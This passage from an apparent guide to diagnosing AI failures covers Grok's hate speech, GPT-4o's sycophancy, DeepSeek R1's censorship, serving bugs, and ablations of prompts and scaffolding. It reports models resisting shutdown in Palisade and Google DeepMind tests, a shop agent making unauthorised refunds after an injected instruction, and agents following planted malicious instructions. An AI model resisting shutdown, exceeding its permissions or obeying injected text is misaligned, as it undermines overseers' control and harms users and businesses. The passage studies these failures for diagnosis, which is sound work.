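The April postmortem makes a good case that each of the three changes did harm, but it is less convincing as an explanation of all the complaints because it gives no failure rates from before and after the reversals. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) had earlier examined five transcripts from a user whose requests all used the high effort setting, so the lower default could not have caused the problem. The turns with invented facts contained no reasoning. He suspected adaptive thinking, which the postmortem doesn't mention. This feature, introduced on 9 February, lets the model decide how long to reason. He suggested turning it off, after which one user reported a huge improvement and another reported none.

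Outsiders found it even harder to tell which change was responsible. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found shallower reasoning and a shift towards editing before researching, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. She linked the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. bcherny replied that this change affected only the display, and that hidden reasoning would look like missing reasoning to anyone studying the stored files. The symptoms she described could still be real, since they fit the causes that Anthropic later published.

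### The serving system as a separate suspect

Anthropic had dealt with a similar wave of complaints the year before, when the fault lay in the serving system (the hardware and software that run the weights and select each token), not in the weights or prompts. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs. From 5 August, a routing error sent some short requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long contexts. On 25 August, a misconfiguration began giving high probabilities to tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer. New token-selection code then triggered a compiler bug that could make the most probable token disappear.

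The serving system fits none of the five layers, so it needs its own entry in the list of changes. A provider can alter it while the weights, the deployer's prompt and the scaffolding stay the same. An investigator who swaps one hosted model for another may also be swapping the servers, and could mistake a routing fault for a fault in the weights. Running the same weights on different servers is a cleaner test. The routing error reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August, but never more than 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, which also offers Claude models. A customer who sent the same requests through Bedrock and Anthropic's own API could have noticed a difference that did not come from the weights.

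Serving faults are common, though many stop or delay an answer rather than make it wrong. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified about 60% of 156 serious incidents at Microsoft as failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model. About 40% of those failures were timeouts.

Overlapping faults also made the first successful rollback look more complete than it was. Willison quotes an early notice in which Anthropic blamed 56.5 hours of poor output from Opus 4.1 on an update to its serving software, which it had since rolled back. But the misconfiguration kept corrupting Sonnet 4's output until 2 September, and the routing error was about to get worse. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two resolved bugs on 9 September and three days later added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second bug.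 Anthropic also rolled back the token-selection code for Sonnet 4 without having reproduced the bug there. This was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that the bug had affected Sonnet 4.

### Older weaknesses and failures with no "before"

Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests over its servers. The change increased the number of requests affected by a routing error that began on 5 August, but it did not cause the error. Someone going by the date alone would have blamed the change. Undoing it would probably have helped, but the error would have remained.

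The compiler bug was older still. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround. It had been hiding a second bug, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. A bisection would correctly identify the August change as the one that brought the failure back, and rolling it back would stop the failure. For a lasting fix, the engineers switched to an exact method.

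Searching for combinations of changes doesn't fully solve this problem. Delta debugging looks for the smallest set of changes that turns yesterday's working version into today's failing one. In a case described in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, it took 470 tests to isolate one change to a debugging program, or 97 after grouping related changes. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) says the method assumes that if a set of changes causes the failure, any larger set containing it does too. That assumption is false when the larger set includes a workaround that makes the failure disappear. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that the classical method also assumes a test always gives the same result. Delta debugging also searches only the changes made after yesterday's version,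 so it can't find a bug that version already contained.

A before-and-after comparison may never reveal a weakness that has existed since launch, such as the shop's missing approval step. Before Anthropic reversed the effort change, bcherny wrote that ideally the company would have used the medium setting from the start. The model would then have reasoned just as little, but users would have had no better version to compare it with, and engineers would have had no change to undo.

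## Altering the system prompt and the user's input

The shop could test Monday's edit by removing one sentence. It is often harder for investigators to find which words mattered, because the prompt is long and nobody has changed it recently, or because one update added many instructions at once. Text is the easiest layer to experiment on, since editing it takes no retraining or new software. The results are harder to interpret, because editing a sentence usually changes more than the instruction it contains.

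### Deleting lines one at a time and in groups

The basic procedure is to delete one line of the prompt, rerun the incident many times, put the line back and go on to the next. Anthropic did something similar when it measured the negative effect of Claude Code's length limits. In a long prompt, a few harmless lines will seem to have caused the failure just by chance, so the investigator should retest every suspect line on fresh runs.

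A line that appears to do nothing may still have an effect. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) removes parts of a prompt to test whether a model can predict which part most affects its answer. One prompt posed a problem about how long workers take to finish a puzzle, asked for a unit conversion, and told the model to report a smaller number than it calculated. The model answered 1 in all five samples with the full prompt, and again in all five without the "smaller number" instruction. When the researchers removed the unit conversion instead, four samples gave 60 and one gave 30, because in that sample the model followed the "smaller number" instruction. One sample is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that one line can hide the effect of another.

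Redundant lines cause a similar problem. If either of two lines is enough to produce the failure, deleting one doesn't change the failure rate, so the investigator wrongly rules out both. The investigator has to delete groups of lines as well. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since a set of 11 instructions has 55 pairs and 2,048 subsets. A faster approach is to delete the whole set and then add each line back alone. This exposes redundant lines, because each brings the failure back by itself. It misses lines that cause the failure only in combination, but deleting single lines from the full prompt finds those.

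### Controls for a deletion

Deleting a sentence also shortens the prompt and shifts everything after it. Suppose the shop runs five versions of its prompt 200 times each, with the forum page in place:

| Monday's sentence about not escalating | Unauthorised refunds | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 60 | |
| Deleted | 2 | That the sentence made no difference |
| Replaced with a neutral sentence of equal length | 3 | That the drop came from a shorter prompt or from shifting the later lines |
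| Reworded with the same meaning | 57 | That the failure depends on one particular phrase |
| Moved to the end of the prompt | 61 | That the sentence had its effect only because of where it stood |

If the neutral sentence had left 55 refunds, the instruction would hardly have mattered. If the rewording had cut refunds to ten, the failure would have depended on the instruction's exact wording, and the next harmless edit might have brought it back or removed it.

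A neutral replacement sentence needs careful wording. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026), which deals with instructions in external data, checks whether an instruction is necessary by deleting it or replacing it with one of three stock sentences. These are worded as background context, as an optional suggestion, or as related context that doesn't define the required workflow. Each wording is guidance on how the model should treat the sentence, so none is quite neutral, and the optional version also omits what the original instruction asked for. A sentence about the shop's opening hours would be better filler. To test whether the force of the instruction matters, the shop could write that the agent "may" settle complaints without escalating them.

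Some evidence suggests that the mere presence of a system prompt has an effect. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) measured how system prompts change the internal computations of 17 models. Prompts that impose restrictions and prompts that lift them changed nearly the same stages to nearly the same degree (a correlation of 0.997). This doesn't show that wording is unimportant, because two prompts can change the same stages and still produce opposite answers. It does suggest that comparing a system prompt with no prompt at all mixes the effect of its wording with the effect of having a prompt.

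A deletion can also change how the model interprets the remaining lines, because instructions qualify one another. Suppose the sentence after Monday's addition is "In all other cases, follow the refund policy." Without the addition, "other" refers to nothing, and it is unclear which cases the policy covers. The measured effect then includes the effect of this new ambiguity. The investigator can avoid this by rewriting the refund sentence to make sense alone and using that version in both arms.

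### Grok in July 2025

The best-known public use of line-by-line ablation followed a failure of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of X can get a reply from it by typing "@grok" in a post. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI explained the incident in a long statement, which the website *Groks instructies* reproduces.

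At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated a code path upstream of the bot, which unintentionally appended 11 outdated instructions to the ones Grok was supposed to receive. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning, and the company disabled Grok on X at about 3:13 p.m. that day. The outdated instructions were in the system prompt, but a fault in the scaffolding had put them there.

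xAI says it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the wording responsible. It blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging, and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. The company deleted all 11 instructions, then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, to confirm that the problem was gone.

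Simulating the original threads was a sensible check, but xAI didn't give failure rates or the number of runs, or say whether it had deleted the three lines separately or together. It also reported nothing about the other eight instructions, including one that called Grok "maximally based" and one that told it to be extremely sceptical of mainstream authority. These may have been harmless, or they may have worsened the effect of the three lines.

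Early reports had blamed a different line. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced the behaviour to a weekend update that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on 8 July too, so the timing of the failure's end doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, on 15 July xAI restored a prompt allowing politically incorrect answers. If the hate speech did not return with it, the weekend line was probably not enough to cause the failure by itself, though it could have contributed alongside the appended lines.

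### Was the failure independent of the model?

xAI also said that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". This is probably true in the sense that the update did not alter the weights. The company added that no other service using its models was affected, which suggests that the weights did not produce the failure without the appended instructions.

The weights may still have contributed. Testing that would require giving other models the same 11 instructions and the same threads, and xAI reported no such test. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a company could plausibly put the second and third in the prompt of an ordinary social media bot. If other models had matched the tone of a hostile thread without adding hate speech, Grok's weights would also be a cause. If they had all failed in the same way, the claim of independence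 would be much stronger. Experts whom CNN interviewed, in a report carried by KION, named reinforcement learning (training that rewards desired outputs) and Grok's personality as possible contributors, but they had no experimental evidence either.

Outsiders could not have found the lines in advance. Willison noted that the line about offending people did not appear in the history of the prompts xAI had published. xAI later released the text in a statement, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of the three lines with failure rates. A rerun on the current Grok would also have used different weights, because xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, according to PolitiFact.

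The New York Times came closest to an outside replication. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through xAI's programming interface, using system prompts from different dates. By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok without these editorial prompts answered more neutrally. This is good evidence that changes to the prompt can shift Grok's answers, but answering survey questions about politics differs greatly from producing hate speech in a thread.

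Grok could also produce similar text without the three lines. CNN asked Grok 4 to adopt a white nationalist tone and got an antisemitic answer, according to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment*. CNN repeated the experiment several times over several days before Grok stopped answering that way. The result doesn't contradict xAI's account of the incident, because CNN had asked for the tone and both the weights and the prompt had changed since 8 July.

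The name "MechaHitler" came back through a different layer, retrieval. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the meme about its own earlier behaviour, according to an xAI post quoted by Willison (2025). xAI mitigated the failure by editing the prompt. It also edited the prompt when Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, but The Decoder (2025) quotes the company as saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". As with rollbacks, the layer that was quickest to fix was not necessarily the one at fault.

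### Changing what the user typed

Musk gave another explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That puts part of the responsibility on the users. An investigator can test this explanation by editing the users' text while holding the system prompt fixed. Replacing the request with a benign paraphrase shows whether the failure depends on an unusual phrase. Cutting only the hostile or manipulative passages shows whether the rest of the message is enough to cause the failure.

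Two exchanges in *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of Grok's conversations on X, call for different edits. In one, a user asked Grok to translate a message of condolence about floods in Nepal, with curse words added and in the style of Snoop Dogg, and Grok did so. The investigator would delete the request about style and keep the rest. In the other, a user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water and then swore at Grok, which gave a factual explanation full of profanity. Nobody had asked for profanity, so the investigator would replace the insult with a polite reminder. If the profanity continued, something other than the user's tone would have to be the cause.

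When the suspect passage came early in a conversation, the investigator again has to choose between editing only the history and restarting from before the passage. If the edited history keeps a reply in which the model had already started swearing, that reply may cause the model to keep swearing. If the model regenerates all the later replies, the user's recorded messages may no longer fit the conversation. A second model can play the user instead, but this adds another source of variation between runs.

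On X, much of the text that Grok responds to comes from people other than the one who summoned it. Removing the summoning user's words and removing the earlier posts in the thread are therefore separate tests. xAI's explanation of the July failure mostly concerns the earlier posts, while Musk's concerns the person making the request. (Instructions hidden in documents also come from third parties, but they raise the further question of who had the authority to give them.)

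### Failures that need a hostile user

If a failure occurs only when somebody tries to provoke it, the deployer might reasonably start with screening or rate limits, but those measures leave most users exposed if ordinary requests also trigger it. Logs don't record intent, so the investigator should run two samples of text in the incident's configuration and measure the failure rate for each. One sample should contain ordinary requests from before the incident, and the other should contain hostile requests like those that preceded the failure.

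Ordinary users can cause most of the failures even when hostile requests fail at a much higher rate. Suppose one request in 1,000 is hostile, and hostile requests fail 40% of the time and ordinary ones 0.1%. A million requests would then produce 400 failures from hostile users and 999 from everyone else. Testing a few dozen ordinary requests would probably reveal no failures, so the ordinary sample has to be much larger than the hostile one.

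In the refund case, the shop would replace the customer's message with several thousand real complaints about damaged goods. Her question was ordinary, so the failure can almost certainly occur without a hostile customer.

The evidence is mixed on how much user input contributed to Grok's failure. xAI said it disabled the bot because of "increased abusive usage", but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that some replies contained Nazi references without any prompting. The threads xAI simulated can't resolve this, because the company chose them for having triggered the failure. Rerunning a random sample of threads from those 16 hours with and without the appended instructions would show how often ordinary users were at risk of getting such replies.

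### The dispute over shutdown resistance

A disagreement over a laboratory test shows how much can depend on the wording of one instruction. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown so they could continue. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran a similar test and argued, in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive.

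In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) summarises Palisade's results for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which he calls the most capable of the 13 models tested. The table shows these figures beside Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions matched roughly by meaning.

| Instruction about shutdown | Palisade: runs in which the model resisted | Google DeepMind: runs in which Gemini did not comply at once |
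|---|---|---|
| None | 88% to 95% (o3, GPT-5, Grok 4) | 93% |
| Allow the shutdown | GPT-5 0%, o3 2%, Grok 4 72% | 16% |
| Allow it even if the task is unfinished | Grok 4 67% | |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | Grok 4 2% | 0% |

The two columns measure different things. Palisade counted runs in which the model managed to continue, while Google DeepMind counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem, including a brief look around before complying. Both found that wording had a large effect. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes Palisade's strongest version, "This should take priority over literally any other instruction", and the group's report that clearer wording "often does not eliminate" resistance.

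Google DeepMind's last step added wording that gave shutdown priority and told Gemini to keep asking for the next problem. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes made no request because it took this to be the way to accept the shutdown. Their strict measure counted that as a failure. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% compliance may therefore have come from telling Gemini how to comply. Testing each addition separately would show how much.

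Their control experiment is more convincing. They returned to the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of their runs. If the models had resisted mainly to survive, some of that resistance should have remained after they finished the maths. Compliance also stayed at 100% when the clearer instructions came with a warning that the model would be wiped and replaced.

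*Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a small replication from a BlueDot course project, supports the effect of wording. In it, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs under Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 under a version of Google DeepMind's. The second result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%, and the replication changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions all at once. It also cites Palisade's finding that resistance was more common when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising because the system prompt is supposed to have more authority, and it illustrates why the controls should include moving an instruction from one to the other.

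Palisade replied that it had never claimed a survival motive and agreed that the models were largely trying to finish their task. How much the clearer wording explains is still in dispute. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than the ones it had written, so part of the difference between the two groups' results comes from wording. But the weights matter too, since the same instruction left GPT-5 at 0% and Grok 4 at 72%. Google DeepMind reported no test of Grok 4. A commenter on its post objected that obeying an explicit order to allow shutdown shows only that the order outweighed the model's reasons to resist. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that they haven't ruled out a weaker preference for self-preservation.

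Palisade also argued that researchers who search hard enough can probably find a prompt that produces almost any behaviour, so it matters how hard they had to search. It said it found shutdown resistance on about its second attempt. It added that researchers can also find prompts that remove a particular behaviour. Incident investigators should treat those prompts with the same caution. If an engineer tries 20 rewordings and reports the one that worked, the result shows that a prompt can prevent the failure, but not that the original wording was unusually bad. The successful wording should at least work on cases that weren't used to choose it. Google DeepMind did this kind of check by giving the instructions it had written for Gemini to o3 and o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

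## Replacing the model's weights

The only useful way to test whether the weights caused a failure is to substitute other weights. An investigator can delete a line from a prompt and still have a working system, but a system without weights produces no output, so its failure rate would fall to zero whatever had gone wrong.

The options follow from how companies train models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual sequence. The company starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in this process.

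### What can stand in for the weights

| Substitute | What the comparison isolates | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier checkpoint of the same model | All the training changes between the two versions, taken together | The system prompt and serving software, if the developer updated them at the same time |
| The same base model without one part of its training | The effect of that part | The effect of any later training, which now starts from different weights |
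| A sibling model from the same developer | Whether the failure is specific to one model in the family | The model's size, and sometimes the base model |
| Another developer's model | Whether a model the deployer could have used instead would have avoided the failure | Almost everything, including the training data, the servers and how well the prompt suits the model |

Leaving out part of the training gives the most precise answer, but for a commercial model usually only the developer can do it. Researchers can run the experiment on small open models. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same 1,000 reasoning examples plus between zero and 30 censored answers to questions about Taiwan. With 30 added, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and censorship of other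 sensitive topics also rose. Scores on three reasoning benchmarks hardly changed, so a routine test of ability would have missed the difference.

A customer who rents a model can often replace it only with another developer's model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested agents built on R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that they were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). If the shop's agent ran on such a model, the shop would have a good reason to switch, but it wouldn't know which part of the training made the difference.

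Such a comparison can miss a fault that the models share, as with the group-chat attacks in *LivePI*. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, so comparing these two on questions about Tibet might show little difference.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

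OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The longer account of 2 May blamed a combination of changes in the update, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

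OpenAI called this an early assessment. The rollback could not test it, because restoring the old checkpoint undid every change at once. Separating the effects of just the three named changes would take eight trained models, one for each combination. OpenAI had tested its changes individually before combining them, but those tests could not have found a fault that arose only from the combination.

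The old checkpoint may also have been an imperfect baseline. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blaming "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". If an earlier update had already made the old checkpoint somewhat sycophantic, comparing it with the new one would understate how much training had contributed.

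OpenAI had compared the old and new weights before the launch, in an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Its A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and it had trained the new version partly on the same kind of rating, so a good result was likely even if the answers had become worse in other ways. The offline evaluations also looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

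The interim prompt fix caused a separate confusion. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced that the company had "launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found a fix. Willison (2025) obtained the prompts from before and after the change. The old one contained an instruction to try to match the user's "vibe", and the new one contained an instruction to avoid sycophantic flattery. Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" instruction was not the cause, although it had appeared to be. Other observers reported that the instruction had been in the prompt for much longer.

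Comparing those two prompts shows what the fix changed, but finding the cause requires the prompts from before and after the sycophancy began. OpenAI says the new prompt mitigated much of the harm, which is plausible because an instruction can counteract a tendency that came from training. The old line may still have made the new weights more sycophantic. Running both checkpoints with both prompts would show whether it did, but OpenAI has not published failure rates for any of the four combinations.

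### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

A system prompt can also affect a model before it is deployed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality.

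ChatGPT's Nerdy setting added a system prompt telling the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Responses with this setting made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The prompt seems to be a cause, but the users differed too, and people who choose a nerdy personality may well talk more about fantasy games.

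The training data provided a better comparison, because OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with those words. If the words had not affected the scores, the figure should have been nearer half.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present in training, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without it. The samples without it could still contain far fewer goblins if their starting rate was lower. OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop in which reinforcement learning rewarded a playful style, some rewarded responses contained goblins, and OpenAI then used model-generated responses as fine-tuning examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many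 examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

The prompt therefore affected both the responses written under it and the weights, and deleting it removes only the first effect. When OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. An investigator looking only at GPT-5.5 would have found no Nerdy prompt and could easily have concluded that no prompt was involved.

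OpenAI's case for this transfer is convincing, but the company has not published the most direct test, which is to train the same base model again without the Nerdy reward. It has since removed that reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If later models stop mentioning goblins, we won't be able to tell from that alone which change was responsible.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company again used a prompt as a stopgap. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the instruction in Codex, which forbade mentions of goblins and several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, so anyone with access to GPT-5.5 in Codex could run the ablation and measure how many of these mentions the instruction suppressed.

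### DeepSeek R1 outside DeepSeek's app

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, users noticed that it wouldn't criticise China's ruling party. CSET cites this as an example of how the software around a model can affect its responses. According to CSET, the refusals disappeared when people downloaded the weights and ran them independently, so they came from a layer that filtered or rewrote responses, not from the model itself.

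Studies of the weights contradict this. Naseh and colleagues report that R1's censorship persists in private deployments. They wrote 30 questions on each of 96 topics that are sensitive in China, and R1 censored every question on 66 topics and over 90% on 86. The censored answers skip the model's usual reasoning and are either explicit refusals or stock replies that praise China without answering the question.

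The distinction may explain part of the disagreement. In a separate collection of about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, only 2.7% of the answers were refusals and the rest were stock replies. Someone who counted only refusals could have concluded that the downloaded weights were mostly uncensored.

Another likely explanation is that many people who ran "R1" at home were running a different model. The full version is too large for a laptop, so DeepSeek also released small Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on R1's outputs, a process known as distillation. Fortune (2025) ran one with eight billion parameters on a MacBook. The model answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and the suppression of Uyghurs but declined to say whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad. CSET does not specify which version its account describes.

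Naseh and colleagues gave their 10,030 prompts to these smaller models and to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. The table shows their results alongside those from a test of DeepSeek's own chat service.

| What ran | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six models distilled from R1 | The researchers' own hardware | Censored 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Microsoft's Azure | Censored 13.4% of the prompts |
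| DeepSeek-V3 with web search | DeepSeek's chat service | The service blocked 28 of 80 other English questions in at least one of five attempts |

R1 censored all of the 10,030 prompts because the researchers kept only prompts that it had censored. This selection exaggerates the gap between R1 and its siblings. But R1 also censored most of the questions in the 96-topic test, which the researchers had not selected that way, so the gap is probably still large.

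The evidence on the distilled models conflicts. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, compared Llama-3.3-70B with a version that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning, and found that only the DeepSeek version censored criticism of the Chinese Communist Party. Because both versions share a base, this suggests that the censorship came from DeepSeek's training. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.15% that Naseh and colleagues measured for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The results may differ partly because Rager and colleagues searched for topics the model refused, and counted refusals to write questions about a topic as well as refusals to answer them. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports a more recent finding by the firm CTGT that models distilled from Chinese ones don't always keep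 the censorship.

CSET is right that DeepSeek's hosted service adds filtering. The chat service test in the table comes from *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026), which recorded the traffic between the service and the browser in March 2025. Some questions triggered a content-filter error before the model had written anything. In other cases, the service sent part or nearly all of an answer and then replaced it with an error message. The filter consistently removed the model's answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in this way, because the answer contained Xi Jinping's name.

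Using DeepSeek's API instead of its app doesn't avoid the filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) sent 646 politically sensitive prompts to R1 through the API, and some returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. To test the weights alone, an investigator has to run them on other servers and confirm that those servers have no filter.

The difference matters to businesses that build on R1. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that a filter on the provider's servers affects only that provider's service, while restrictions in the weights are copied along with the weights.

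### A failure that follows the checkpoint

The best evidence that a failure comes from the weights is that it persists when the investigator changes the prompt, scaffolding and inputs, but disappears when only the checkpoint changes. But this shows only that something in the training between the two checkpoints made the difference under the conditions tested. To find out which part, the investigator needs evidence from the training itself, such as OpenAI's audit of the Nerdy reward.

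R1's censorship comes fairly close to this pattern. It appears outside DeepSeek's service and across dozens of topics. When Naseh and colleagues translated their English prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The AI company Perplexity trained R1 further on 40,000 prompts about censored topics and released the result as R1-1776, which showed none of the same censorship patterns on the 10,030 prompts. The researchers accessed R1-1776 through Perplexity's servers, so both the weights and the serving system had changed.

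The precision at which the servers store the weights can also matter. Rager and colleagues found a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776 robust to censorship, but when they quantised it (stored each weight with less precision to save memory), refusals in line with the party's positions came back. An investigator therefore has to match the precision as well as the checkpoint.

The espresso machine refund doesn't fit the pattern, because deleting either Monday's sentence or the injected one almost entirely stopped unauthorised refunds with the same weights. If using another checkpoint also stopped them, the weights would be one of several causes.

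## Crossing models with scaffolding

Replacing the weights shows how much they matter under the scaffolding used in the test. Under different scaffolding, the same replacement might matter much more or hardly at all. To find out, researchers run several models with several scaffolds (complete scaffolding programs, such as Claude Code). At least seven such experiments appeared in 2026, and their results conflict on whether the weights or the scaffolding matters more.

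### Where scaffolding fails

Zhang and colleagues, in *When Agents Fail*, divide scaffolding into six parts, and the other studies contain a failure for each.

Observation turns the raw result of a tool call into text for the model. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash with the Nanobot scaffold. In 38 of them, a tool result the model had never seen was replaced by a notice that text had been shortened.

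Context assembly selects what goes into each request. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) switched off the summarising of old turns, and one Qwen model's history then overflowed the input limit in 67 of 72 runs on browser tasks.

Control flow determines when the scaffolding queries the model again, retries or stops. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) studied what happens when a response reaches the maximum length. Claude Code asks the model to continue, but OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, doesn't. With one model, 34 OpenCode runs ended at that limit and all but one failed. With a higher limit, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though chance could explain the gain (p = 0.076).

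Tool execution turns the model's requests into actions. In one version of Wang and colleagues' own scaffold, the model had to search for a tool and then call it through a second, general-purpose tool. Models often called the tool directly by name instead, and the scaffold rejected the call. This happened in 95 of 96 Qwen runs on clinical calculations, and those runs used three times as many tokens for the same score.

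Memory carries information from one step or session to the next. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested agents in a simulated bank. Adding 80 harmless memory entries about the customer's history raised the share of cases with a rule violation from 9.6% to 11.1%.

Permissions determine which requested actions go ahead. Huyut's simulated bank carried out every action the agent requested, much like the shop's refund tool. When a second copy of the same model had to approve each action and message first, violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4%, and the agents did not wrongly refuse more requests. The reviewer did not help with time limits on cancelling loans, probably because it made the same date mistakes as the agent.

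### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every model runs with every scaffold on the same tasks, preferably several times. Wang and colleagues write the average score of model $m$ with scaffold $h$ in run $\sigma$ as

$$\bar y_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the scores. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is the difference between the model's average across all scaffolds and that mean, and the scaffold effect $\beta_h$ is the same for a scaffold across all models. The last term, $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$, is the difference between one run and the average for its pair. The interaction residual $\gamma_{mh}$ is the part of a pair's average that the two separate effects don't explain:

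$$\gamma_{mh} = \bar y_{mh} - \bar y_{m\cdot} - \bar y_{\cdot h} + \bar y_{\cdot\cdot}$$

where a dot means an average over all models or all scaffolds.

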